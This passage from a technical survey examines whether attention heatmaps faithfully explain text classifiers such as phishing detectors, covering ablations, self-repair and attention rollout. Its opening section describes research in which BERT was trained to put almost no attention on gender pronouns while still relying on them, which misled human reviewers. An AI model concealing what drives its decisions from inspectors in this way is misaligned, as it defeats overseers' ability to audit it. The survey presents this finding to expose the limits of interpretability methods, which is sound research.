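*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can learn to put almost no attention on chosen words while still using them. The model produces these weights itself, so the objection about altered weights does not apply.

In one task, the model had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, which the pronouns revealed. An ordinary BERT model put 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns, averaged over heads, and was 100% accurate. The manipulated model put less than 0.001% of its attention on them and was still 99.9% accurate. BERT was only 72.8% accurate with the pronouns anonymised, so the manipulated model must have been using them. On a sentiment task, two smaller models lost much of their accuracy when manipulated, but BERT did not.

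Pruthi and colleagues then tested what readers make of such weights. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions, with highlights, from each of several recurrent models that classified people as physicians or surgeons. All the models relied on gender. With the ordinary weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights they said this of none. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. (Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary scored 1.00, because they usually marked a single uninformative word.)

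There were only three readers, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the accuracy figures do not depend on them. Information from the pronouns can reach the output in ways that the weights do not show. In the recurrent model, for example, it had already spread to neighbouring positions, and the model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly after Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero.

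These experiments show that a word can influence a detector's decision without being highlighted, though they do not show that ordinary training hides words in this way. A company that buys a phishing detector therefore can't rule out a shortcut, such as reliance on the sender's country, by checking that the heatmaps never highlight it.

### What agreement between methods can show

Jain and Wallace's correlation test depends on gradients and leave-one-out scores being good enough to judge attention by. They thought only that disagreement with several measures should worry practitioners, and did not regard either measure as ground truth. Later researchers went further and used higher agreement as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

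In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether the other methods agree with each other. They used five attribution methods, including LIME, to explain the decisions of a recurrent classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights from all layers into one score per word.

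Attention agreed poorly with every method in both models, and mean tau never exceeded 0.32. But in DistilBERT the attribution methods also disagreed with one another. The table shows three pairs of these methods on IMDB.

| Pair of attribution methods | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

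Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, so the tau of 0.11 between them is particularly striking. None of the methods can serve as a standard for the others. A low tau can exaggerate a disagreement. In one DistilBERT example, the heatmaps looked fairly alike and most highlighted *technically*, but the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ranked the other words differently.

Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by agreement. High agreement also proves little. In the four-token email from earlier, the weights are 0.55 for the full stop, 0.20 for *urgent*, 0.15 for *attached* and 0.10 for *invoice*. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to each token's value is the token's weight. Ranking the tokens by gradient therefore gives the same order as ranking them by weight, so tau is 1.

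Leave-one-out agrees perfectly too. If we delete a token, softmax divides its weight among the others in proportion, and the score changes by

α(s − v) / (1 − α)

where α is the token's weight, v its value and s the original score of 0.7525. Deleting the full stop changes the score by +0.86, *urgent* by −0.56, *attached* by +0.22 and *invoice* by −0.14. By size, this is again the order of the weights. But if we rank the tokens by the size of what each adds to the score (its weight times its value), only two of the six pairs are in the same order as the weights, and tau is −0.33. The same heatmap passes two comparisons perfectly and fails the third.

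The attention weight is a factor in both the gradient and the leave-one-out formula here, as it is in Jain and Wallace's averaging model. Some of the high agreement they found in that model therefore probably comes from this shared factor. Their result for the recurrent model is harder to dismiss, because on single texts such as film reviews, the other methods agree with one another in that kind of model but not with attention. This still doesn't prove that attention is wrong, since several methods can share a mistake.

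Neely and colleagues suggest instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. This check measures plausibility, so it would not have caught the misleading attention weights that Pruthi and colleagues produced.

### The case for attribution methods

Attention may be unnecessary for finding out which words mattered. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that people usually show attention weights for this purpose, and that attribution methods are designed for it. Those methods generally account for the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects a single step, with more computation after it. They also note that researchers keep judging attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why researchers don't just use the gradients.

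They consider convenience a poor reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also distinguish how sensitive the output is to a word, which the gradient measures, from how much the word contributed, which is measured by multiplying the gradient by the word's vector. In the four-token detector, multiplying each token's gradient by its value gives the token's exact contribution, including the minus sign for *attached*.

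Bibal and colleagues reply that it would be useful if attention weights could also serve as explanations, since models learn them anyway. They add that the debate has prompted researchers to improve the weights. These arguments support further research on attention but don't give an analyst reason to trust current heatmaps.

The results of Neely and colleagues are a more serious difficulty for Bastings and Filippova's advice to use an attribution method. For a transformer, that advice is incomplete, because the choice of method can change the ranking of words almost completely. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some attribution methods are unreliable, that deleting words can produce unnatural texts, and that one score per word can hardly explain a deep network fully. They also leave room for attention for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do or helping people finish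 a task faster. They show that there is no special reason to use attention to explain a flag, but a detector's builder would still have to test whichever attribution method replaces it.

### Training for more faithful attention

Other researchers asked why recurrent models are so indifferent to their weights, and tried to change this. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found that the vectors at different positions are often very similar. A weighted average of nearly equal vectors is almost the same whatever the weights are. The remedy was to penalise similar vectors in training, or to force them apart. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the evaluation covered twelve datasets. Accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary models, and Bastings and Filippova report that erasing the vectors with large weights changed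 the model's decisions more easily than before. (The evidence also included better agreement with Integrated Gradients, which is worth less after Neely and colleagues' results.)

Tutek and Šnajder's method of keeping each vector close to its own word had a similar effect. Shuffling the weights on IMDB lowered an ordinary recurrent model's F1 by 13.4 points from 88.3. With their method, F1 fell by 43.3 points from 87.1. They also computed the model's prediction when each word's vector in turn had all the weight. On a news task, the ordinary model's average per-word probability was 0.89, so almost any word's vector could produce the decision by itself. Their method reduced the average to 0.62. A model must be sensitive to its weights for them to explain its decisions, but the words with the largest weights could still be the wrong ones. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof".

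In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) gave each word in the vocabulary an extra learned score that does not depend on context, and used it to scale the word's contribution. They tested this with five kinds of network, including BERT, by deleting the word an explanation ranked highest and counting how often the predicted class changed.

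The simplest version of the method made the plain weights slightly less faithful on average. The share of changed predictions fell from 8.4% to 7.3% with one form of attention and from 5.4% to 4.3% with another. With each weight multiplied by its gradient, the shares rose from 11.7% to 14.0% and from 8.2% to 11.8%. A builder who adopted this method but still showed plain weights could therefore end up with a less faithful heatmap.

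In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found that making attention sparse, so that only a few words receive any weight, did not solve the problem of unclear highlights on three text classification tasks. The few positions that received weight did not correspond to a few influential words, because each position still depended only weakly on its own word. They conclude that sparsity may even make attention less suitable for understanding a model.

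More recent work uses sparse attention for a different purpose, to simplify the internal steps that a researcher has to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing transformer to make its attention sparse. In a case study of how the sparse model gets from *large* to *small*, five attention components carried 80% of the direct influence between the two. The same analysis of the ordinary model was much more complicated. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says that sparse attention makes such analyses easier, and lists the need for extra training as its drawback. These results do not address Meister and colleagues' objection to word highlights.

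Another approach trains attention weights to match the words that people have marked as important. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising and note that several studies also found better accuracy. But this training directly rewards plausibility, so a heatmap could become more convincing without becoming more faithful to how the detector makes its decisions.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

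Most of these experiments used recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, whereas many current detectors are transformers with dozens or hundreds of heads. The finding that swapping the weights barely matters does not hold for all models and tasks. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which altering the weights did little harm to recurrent models that classified single texts, but significantly degraded transformers and models for translation or for comparing two texts. Attention is the only step in which a transformer moves information between positions, so changing the weights would be expected to have some effect. The degradation shows that attention as a whole is important to a transformer, but it does not show that the word with the largest weight is important to a particular output.

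In recurrent models, by contrast, extra layers before the attention layer seem to make the model's decisions depend less on the attention weights. In preliminary experiments on IMDB, Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer before the attention layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

Two of the findings against attention hold for transformers. Neely and colleagues found that attention agreed poorly with other explanation methods in DistilBERT, and Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to give little attention weight to words it still relied on. The best evidence in favour of attention is Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that a recurrent model's weights help a simpler model, but they tested only recurrent classifiers. There is little evidence on faithfulness training in transformers. Chrysostomou and Aletras included BERT, but they put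 a separate attention layer on top of it and left the weights inside BERT for future work.

Of the two phishing detectors described earlier, the one by Eskandarian and colleagues applies attention after a recurrent network, much like the models in this debate, so its builders have particular reason to check whether shuffling the attention weights changes the score. Sajad's detector is a transformer, and shuffling its weights would probably change the score but would not show which words in the email were responsible.

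## Experiments that remove words, weights or heads

In an ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises part of an email or detector and measures how the score changes. Jain and Wallace rearranged all the attention weights at once, whereas an ablation can target a single word or head. This makes it a more direct test of a highlight, but the result depends on what the researcher removes and what replaces it.

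### What each kind of removal changes

The four-token email from earlier scores 0.7525 against a threshold of 0.5. Setting the weight of *urgent* to 0 and leaving the other weights alone removes the word's contribution of 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.1525. Deleting the word, as in the leave-one-out test, also rescales the other weights, which gives a score of 0.1525 / 0.8, or about 0.19. Either way, the detector no longer flags the email.

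For the full stop, the two methods give opposite answers.

| Token removed | Score, other weights unchanged | Score, other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| *invoice* | 0.5525 | 0.6139 |
| *attached* | 0.8275 | 0.9735 |
| *urgent* | 0.1525 | 0.1906 |
| full stop | 0.7250 | 1.6111 |

The full stop looks like the least important token when the other weights are left unchanged and the most important when they are rescaled, because only rescaling returns the sink's weight to the other tokens. A finding that removing a token changed the score is therefore incomplete unless the researchers also say what they did with the other weights.

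In a larger detector, these methods also test different claims. If a researcher deletes a word from the email, the detector recomputes everything, so the result shows how it would score an email without that word. Setting a weight to 0 inside the detector leaves the word in the text, and its information can still reach the output through other positions and heads, as the pronouns' information did in Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent classifier. This method therefore tests only whether the score depends on what one attention layer takes from one position. Removing a whole head blocks everything the head adds at every position. It can show that the detector needs the head, but not which words the head was using.

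### Counting removals until the verdict changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from 24 text classifiers, which sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some applied attention to words, and others applied it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith always removed weights from the last attention layer, rescaled the rest and recomputed only the final classification. They argue that without rescaling, the vector representing the text would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

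The first test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* removed a single attention weight. The table shows the share of texts on which this changed the verdict, added up from the paper's figures for recurrent models that apply attention to sentences last.

| Dataset | Sentence with the largest weight removed | Another sentence removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 14.4% | 3.6% |
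| Amazon (ratings) | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the verdict about two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights contain some information about importance. But on at least 85% of the texts, the verdict stayed the same without that sentence, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to choose from. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

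To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, largest weight first, until the verdict changed. They then checked whether another order would have changed it with fewer removals. In the four-token email, removing the largest weights first takes two removals. Removing the full stop raises the score to 1.61, and then removing *urgent* lowers it to exactly 0.5, which is no longer above the threshold. Another order ranks the tokens by gradient, which is how strongly the score responds to a small change in each attention weight. In this detector, the gradient is the token's value, so *urgent* goes first and one removal is enough.

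The trained models behaved much like the example. In sixteen of them, a network mixed information between neighbouring items before the last attention layer. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. The attention order usually did better than a random order.

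Whatever the order of removal, the model's decision often changed only late in the process. For some combinations of model, dataset and order, the decision stayed the same for at least half of the texts until nearly everything had been removed. An analyst could hardly use an explanation of several hundred words, even if every one of them was necessary.

However, in 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest gradient changed the verdict less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. In all 24, removing the item with the largest product of gradient and weight changed the verdict more often than removing the item with the largest weight. So for a heatmap that highlights one word, the product is a better way to choose that word than the weight, while the gradient alone is not clearly better.

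The models without a mixing network needed far fewer removals, and in those models attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. This counts against using attention to explain phishing detectors like the one by Eskandarian and colleagues, which applies attention after a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith did not test attention with several heads, so their numbers don't apply directly to transformers.

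Counting the removals needed to change a verdict also works better for some verdicts than for others. Deleting words from an email about lunch will rarely turn it into phishing, so the verdict would never change for many emails that a detector passes. Serrano and Smith excluded such texts from their counts. The same rule could exclude many of a detector's misses, which are often the cases a security team most wants to understand.

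### Keeping or removing the highlighted words

Two common measures avoid the need for a change of verdict, because they use the model's confidence instead. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 in a benchmark called ERASER. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its original verdict on a text x. Then:

- Comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the confidence after removing the highlighted words. It should be high, since the model should miss the words it relied on.
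- Sufficiency is f(x) minus the confidence when only the highlighted words remain. It should be low, since those words should be enough.

The result depends on how many words count as highlighted. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranking.

We can apply both measures to the four-token email if we use the score in place of confidence and rescale the weights. If only the full stop is highlighted, both results are poor, with comprehensiveness at 0.7525 − 1.6111, or −0.86, and sufficiency at 0.7525 − 0.05, or 0.70. If only *urgent* is highlighted, comprehensiveness is 0.56 and sufficiency is −2.25, because the word alone would score 3.0. *Urgent* correctly does better on both measures, although the full stop has the largest weight.

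However, either sufficiency or comprehensiveness can give a correct highlight a poor result. If an email contains two phrases that would each justify a flag and the heatmap shows only one, sufficiency is good but comprehensiveness is close to 0, because the other phrase keeps the score up. The opposite can happen when an email is suspicious only because *password* and *click the link below* occur together. Removing either phrase lowers the score a lot, but neither is sufficient by itself. A poor result on one measure may therefore reflect how the evidence is spread through the email, and a researcher needs both measures to tell.

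### Checking the direction of a highlight

Averages over many words can hide a basic error at the top of the ranking, where the darkest word is actually evidence against the verdict. Liu and colleagues designed a test for this. For each text, they take the token x* with the largest explanation weight w, ignoring its sign, then replace the token and measure the loss of confidence:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

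If w and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation is wrong about the direction of the token's effect. This is called a faithfulness violation. Attention weights are always positive, so for them a violation means that the model became more confident without its most attended token.

The table shows how often this happened with reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). It also shows how the results change when the weight is multiplied by its gradient, or by only the gradient's size or sign.

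| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In the second row, multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves every number positive, so it can't correct a wrong sign. The improvement must come from choosing a different top token, one that more often supports the verdict. Raw attention weights therefore often give the wrong top token here, and they can't show whether that token counted for or against the verdict.

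Kobayashi and colleagues' weighted norms, which like raw attention are never negative, did about as badly. For nearly all the methods, violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the model. On two image models, raw attention had violation rates of about 40% but still did at least as well on sufficiency as attention multiplied by its gradient. So a good sufficiency result does not rule out that the most darkly highlighted part of the input counted against the decision.

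As with other ablations, the result of this test can depend on how the token is removed. In the four-token email, removing the full stop lowers the score without rescaling, which counts as a pass, but raises it with rescaling, which counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three methods: deleting the token, setting its attention to 0, and replacing it with a mask token. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one method but hides disagreements between them. Someone testing a phishing detector could report the three results separately with little extra work.

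### Removing attention heads

Two studies from 2019 removed whole heads from transformers. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that a large percentage of the heads in trained models can be removed at test time with little effect on performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a gate that training could close and penalised the model for every open gate. In an English-to-Russian translation model, removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part that processes the input lowered the score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The last heads removed were specialised and often had roles a linguist could recognise.

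If a detector can do without most of its heads, a heatmap that averages over all of them may mostly show weights the detector doesn't need. The few heads that survive pruning are good candidates for closer study.

But these experiments measure average performance over a dataset, and an analyst needs to explain the decision on one email. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test emails are a rare kind of invoice fraud, and that the detector recognises them with a single head. Removing that head would turn 20 correct flags into misses and lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. In a pruning study, the head would count as dispensable, even though the detector needed it to flag those 20 emails.

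A head can also seem dispensable because another one does the same job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines a simple model in which F hidden features carry the signal and H heads are available to detect them. With two variants of the softmax that let irrelevant heads reduce their weights, about H − F heads can be removed without significant loss. If there are eight heads and three features, about five heads can be removed, but the remaining three are essential. (After each removal, the researchers also scaled up the output of the other heads to keep its overall size constant.) The effect of removing a head therefore depends on which heads have already been removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) likewise cites recent evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads.

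Claims in reviews of this literature are worth checking against the original papers. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with demonstrating that head ablation can validate attention as an explanation. But Wiegreffe and Pinter removed no heads in their four tests, and their recurrent classifiers had only a single attention layer. The review also attributes to Serrano and Smith a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and ablation rankings "across BERT heads", but Serrano and Smith did not test BERT, and they list multi-head attention among what they left out.

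Kadem and Zheng also overstate the pruning result, writing that Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the model. The figure is the share of heads removed from one part of the model, 38 out of 48, and a transformer has many parameters outside its heads. The review's general point that looking at attention patterns is no substitute for intervening on them doesn't depend on these errors, but its specific support for attention as an explanation does depend on them, because the debate's main defence of attention contains no evidence from head ablation.

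### Raising attention to chosen words

If attention to a word causes its influence, more attention should produce more influence. Dangal and Shakya tested this on four language models that predict the next word. They chose articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help a model retain earlier context. They added a constant to the raw attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, 2.0, average attention to these tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

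They then measured whether the models lost less performance over distance. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the total effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

The words themselves did matter, at least in OPT-1.3B. When Dangal and Shakya replaced all the prepositions in the 60 tokens before a target word, the model's probability for that word fell by 0.095 on average, compared with 0.068 when they replaced the same number of random content words. Estimates from repeat runs differed by up to a factor of two. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information the model has gathered at their positions, which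 matters more than how much attention they receive afterwards.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a limited test of it. The models have between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of them is a detector. Both LLaMA results come from only two random seeds, so the harm to the larger LLaMA model is preliminary. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the expected benefits that failed to appear were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They made that check with a constant of 2.0, whereas the larger LLaMA model's worst result came with a constant of 0.1.

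Raising attention everywhere also does not separate the effects of individual heads. It could help in one head and do harm in another, and the two effects would cancel out. The result is good evidence against assuming that adjusting average attention controls influence, but weaker evidence about a specific head in a specific detector.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head or neuron from a language model, other parts often change what they contribute, so the output changes less than expected. This is called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, "backup" heads contributed more after researchers removed the heads that normally supply a name. Researchers also saw self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. If a detector behaves this way, removing an important head may barely change the score, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the head did not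 contribute.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backup parts were already working against the removed part before the removal, whereas the usual reading is that they switch on in response to the damage. They call such a part a counterweight. Suppose that in an invented detector, head A adds 0.8 to the score, head B adds 0.1 minus half of whatever A adds, and the rest of the detector adds 0.2. B's contribution is then −0.3, and the score is 0.7. Without A, B adds 0.1 and the score is 0.3. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.4, half of what A supplied, so B seems to have compensated for the other half, although it followed the same rule before and after the removal.

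A single removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it gives only one point on a curve. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

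λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

If later components switch on when the signal disappears, their contribution should stay flat at first and then jump, whereas if they are counterweights, it should change linearly with the dose. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

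Standard ablations look less neutral on this scale. Suppose a neuron in a phishing detector has an activation of 6 on a phishing email and 2 on a harmless version of it. Setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the harmless email. If the two activations are 6 and 5, setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of −11. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is close to neutral overall but not for each pair, and replacing it with the activation from a random item gives a dose that depends on the item. Two studies that both "removed" the same neuron could therefore have applied very different doses.

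The relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and measured the effect at a single token. They also picked components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the pattern, so other kinds of self-repair may also occur.

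Even so, their account implies that a head can add a lot to the score even if removing it has a small effect. Removing head A from the invented detector lowers the score by 0.4, but A itself adds 0.8. Measures like the one Bouger and colleagues used on a prompt-injection detector estimate what a head itself adds by comparing its output with the direction that separates the verdicts. A researcher who reports both numbers can see whether other components offset the head.

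### Inputs unlike the training data

A more general objection applies to nearly every experiment in this section. A detector learns from complete emails, so if an ablation changes its score, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* about the usual replacements, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks. In their view, the result then reflects how the model extrapolates to inputs it has never seen.

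The severity of this problem depends on the ablation. Deleting *urgent* from an email usually leaves an ordinary email, but removing words one after another until the verdict changes can leave a fragment such as *your the account of*, which resembles neither phishing nor normal correspondence. A detector that has learned the Enron shortcut, and gives high scores to anything unlike that company's emails, might flag the fragment just because it is odd. Sufficiency is especially prone to this problem because measuring it means running the detector on a handful of isolated words.

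Serrano and Smith's rescaling and Liu and colleagues' three replacement methods partly solve this problem. Rescaling keeps the vector for the whole text at a normal size, but its direction can still be unusual. Using three replacement methods guards against the quirks of any one, but all three still give the model unfamiliar inputs. For heads, researchers often use an average output instead of zero. Kadem and Zheng accept that this reduces the problem but note that the average can itself be unusual for an unusual input.

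Ahmad and colleagues' paired statements go further, since both statements in a pair are normal text and the replacement value comes from one of them. A detector's builder could similarly write a harmless version of each phishing email, for example by replacing the fake web address with the official one. Combining one email's activation with the other email's text is still artificial, but each part is realistic. Good pairs take work to write, and they are much harder to write for malicious files than for emails.

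Madsen and colleagues instead change the training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens. Each block of text gets a random masking rate between 0 and 1, so the model trains on blocks with almost nothing masked and blocks with almost everything masked. It learns to treat a mask as missing information, so replacing a word with a mask no longer creates an unusual input.

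Madsen and colleagues' attribution method uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the mask's vector to the word's vector, rather than comparing the two directly. Training covers only the ends of this line, although they describe it as a path through states the model was trained on. A vector halfway between the mask and *urgent*, for example, is not a token and never occurs in a text. Simply replacing the word with the mask would avoid this problem.

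Masking a word may not remove its information, even if the model was trained with masks, because a model that has learned to fill in gaps may predict the word from its neighbours. If it can predict *password* from *please confirm your ... to avoid account suspension*, masking the word might hardly change the score, even though the detector relies on the request for a password.

For a detector, the easiest version of this approach is to mask random words in the training emails during fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues say earlier work has done this with other models. The masking rates need to cover those used in the later tests, because a detector fine-tuned only on emails with a tenth of their words masked is not prepared for a sufficiency test that hides 95% of them.

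## Following attention through several layers

Ablation can show that a detector's score depends on a word, but not how information from that word reached the output. Researchers try to find out by tracing attention paths, which are chains of attention weights that lead from an input word through successive layers to the output. Tracing these paths could also correct for positions that mix information from several words.

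### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the weights of all layers into one number per input word. Both begin by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix W per layer. Because the model also adds each position's previous vector to the attention output, Abnar and Zuidema give half of the total weight to the position itself:

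A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across all L layers:

Rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path, then adds the results for all paths that connect the same input word to the same output position. The row for the position that produces the verdict contains each input word's share, and these shares add up to 1.

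Suppose again that the four-token detector has an extra layer, which turns the full stop's position into a mixture of 40% *urgent* and 60% full stop. (The formula gives this mixture if that position puts a weight of 0.8 on *urgent* and 0.2 on itself.) *Urgent* now has two paths to the score. The direct path has a weight of 0.20, and the path through the full stop's position has a weight of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, so rollout gives *urgent* a total of 0.42. It gives the full stop 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33. We use the final step's weights unchanged because that step adds no previous vector in this detector.

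Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow between the score and each word. For *urgent*, 0.20 can flow directly. The route through the full stop's position can carry another 0.40, the capacity of the narrower of its two pipes, so the total is 0.60. The method calculates each word's flow separately, so several words can use the same pipe and the results can add up to more than 1.

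| Token | Weight in the last layer | Rollout | Flow | Actual contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *invoice* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| *attached* | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| *urgent* | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.260 |
| full stop | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.017 |

Both methods correctly move *urgent* to the top, but they still rank the full stop second, although it contributes almost nothing. They also rank *attached* above *invoice*, even though *attached* lowers the score.

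Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores computed up to each of three layers.

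| Layer | Plain weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Third | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Last | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did much better than the last layer's weights, but the first layer's weights did almost as well without any path tracing. This is not very surprising, because in the first layer each position still contains only its own word. A builder who wants to show that rollout improves a heatmap should therefore compare rollout with the weights from each layer, not only the last.

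The correlations with gradients were much weaker for DistilBERT on sentences from film reviews, at 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues later found that attribution methods hardly agree with one another in DistilBERT, so a low correlation with gradients doesn't prove that rollout is wrong. Still, the good results on verbs may not carry over to other models and tasks.

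Rollout also has a problem with models that generate text, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose a text has three tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the last position to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although no position gave the first token extra weight. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 1. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. Without this correction, rollout may make the start of every email look suspicious when applied to a detector built on a language model, and attention sinks would make this worse.

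### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the values that those weights multiply and the small network that follows attention in each layer. If that network erased everything a position had collected about *urgent*, the rollout share of *urgent* would stay the same. Rollout also assumes an equal split between old and new information, but the real proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors and varies between positions.

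Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout gives the same heatmap for every possible verdict. A phishing detector's heatmap for an email would be the same whether it was meant to explain "phishing" or "legitimate". Rollout also can't separate positive from negative contributions, so it may give a high score to a word whose effects along different paths cancel out.

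### Adding gradients and relevance

To recover this information, Chefer and colleagues combine two measures of each attention weight's contribution to a chosen verdict. One is the gradient of the verdict's score with respect to that weight. In the four-token detector, this gradient equals the token's value (3.0 for *urgent* and −0.5 for *attached*).

The other measure comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen verdict and passes it backwards, dividing it among each step's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the original four-token detector, *urgent* supplied 79.7% of the score and would receive that share of the relevance, while *attached* would receive −10.0%. The same procedure works for the small networks between attention steps, which rollout ignores.

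Attention complicates dividing relevance because it multiplies two quantities the model has computed, the weights and the values. Giving each the full relevance would double the total, so Chefer and colleagues rescale both parts to keep the total at 1. In layers that multiply by learned parameters, they divide relevance only among inputs with a positive contribution.

For each layer, they then compute

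Ā = I + mean over heads of (G ⊙ R)⁺

where G contains the gradients of the attention weights and R their relevance. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two entry by entry, and ⁺ means replacing negative results with 0. Finally, they multiply the matrices Ā across layers, as in rollout.

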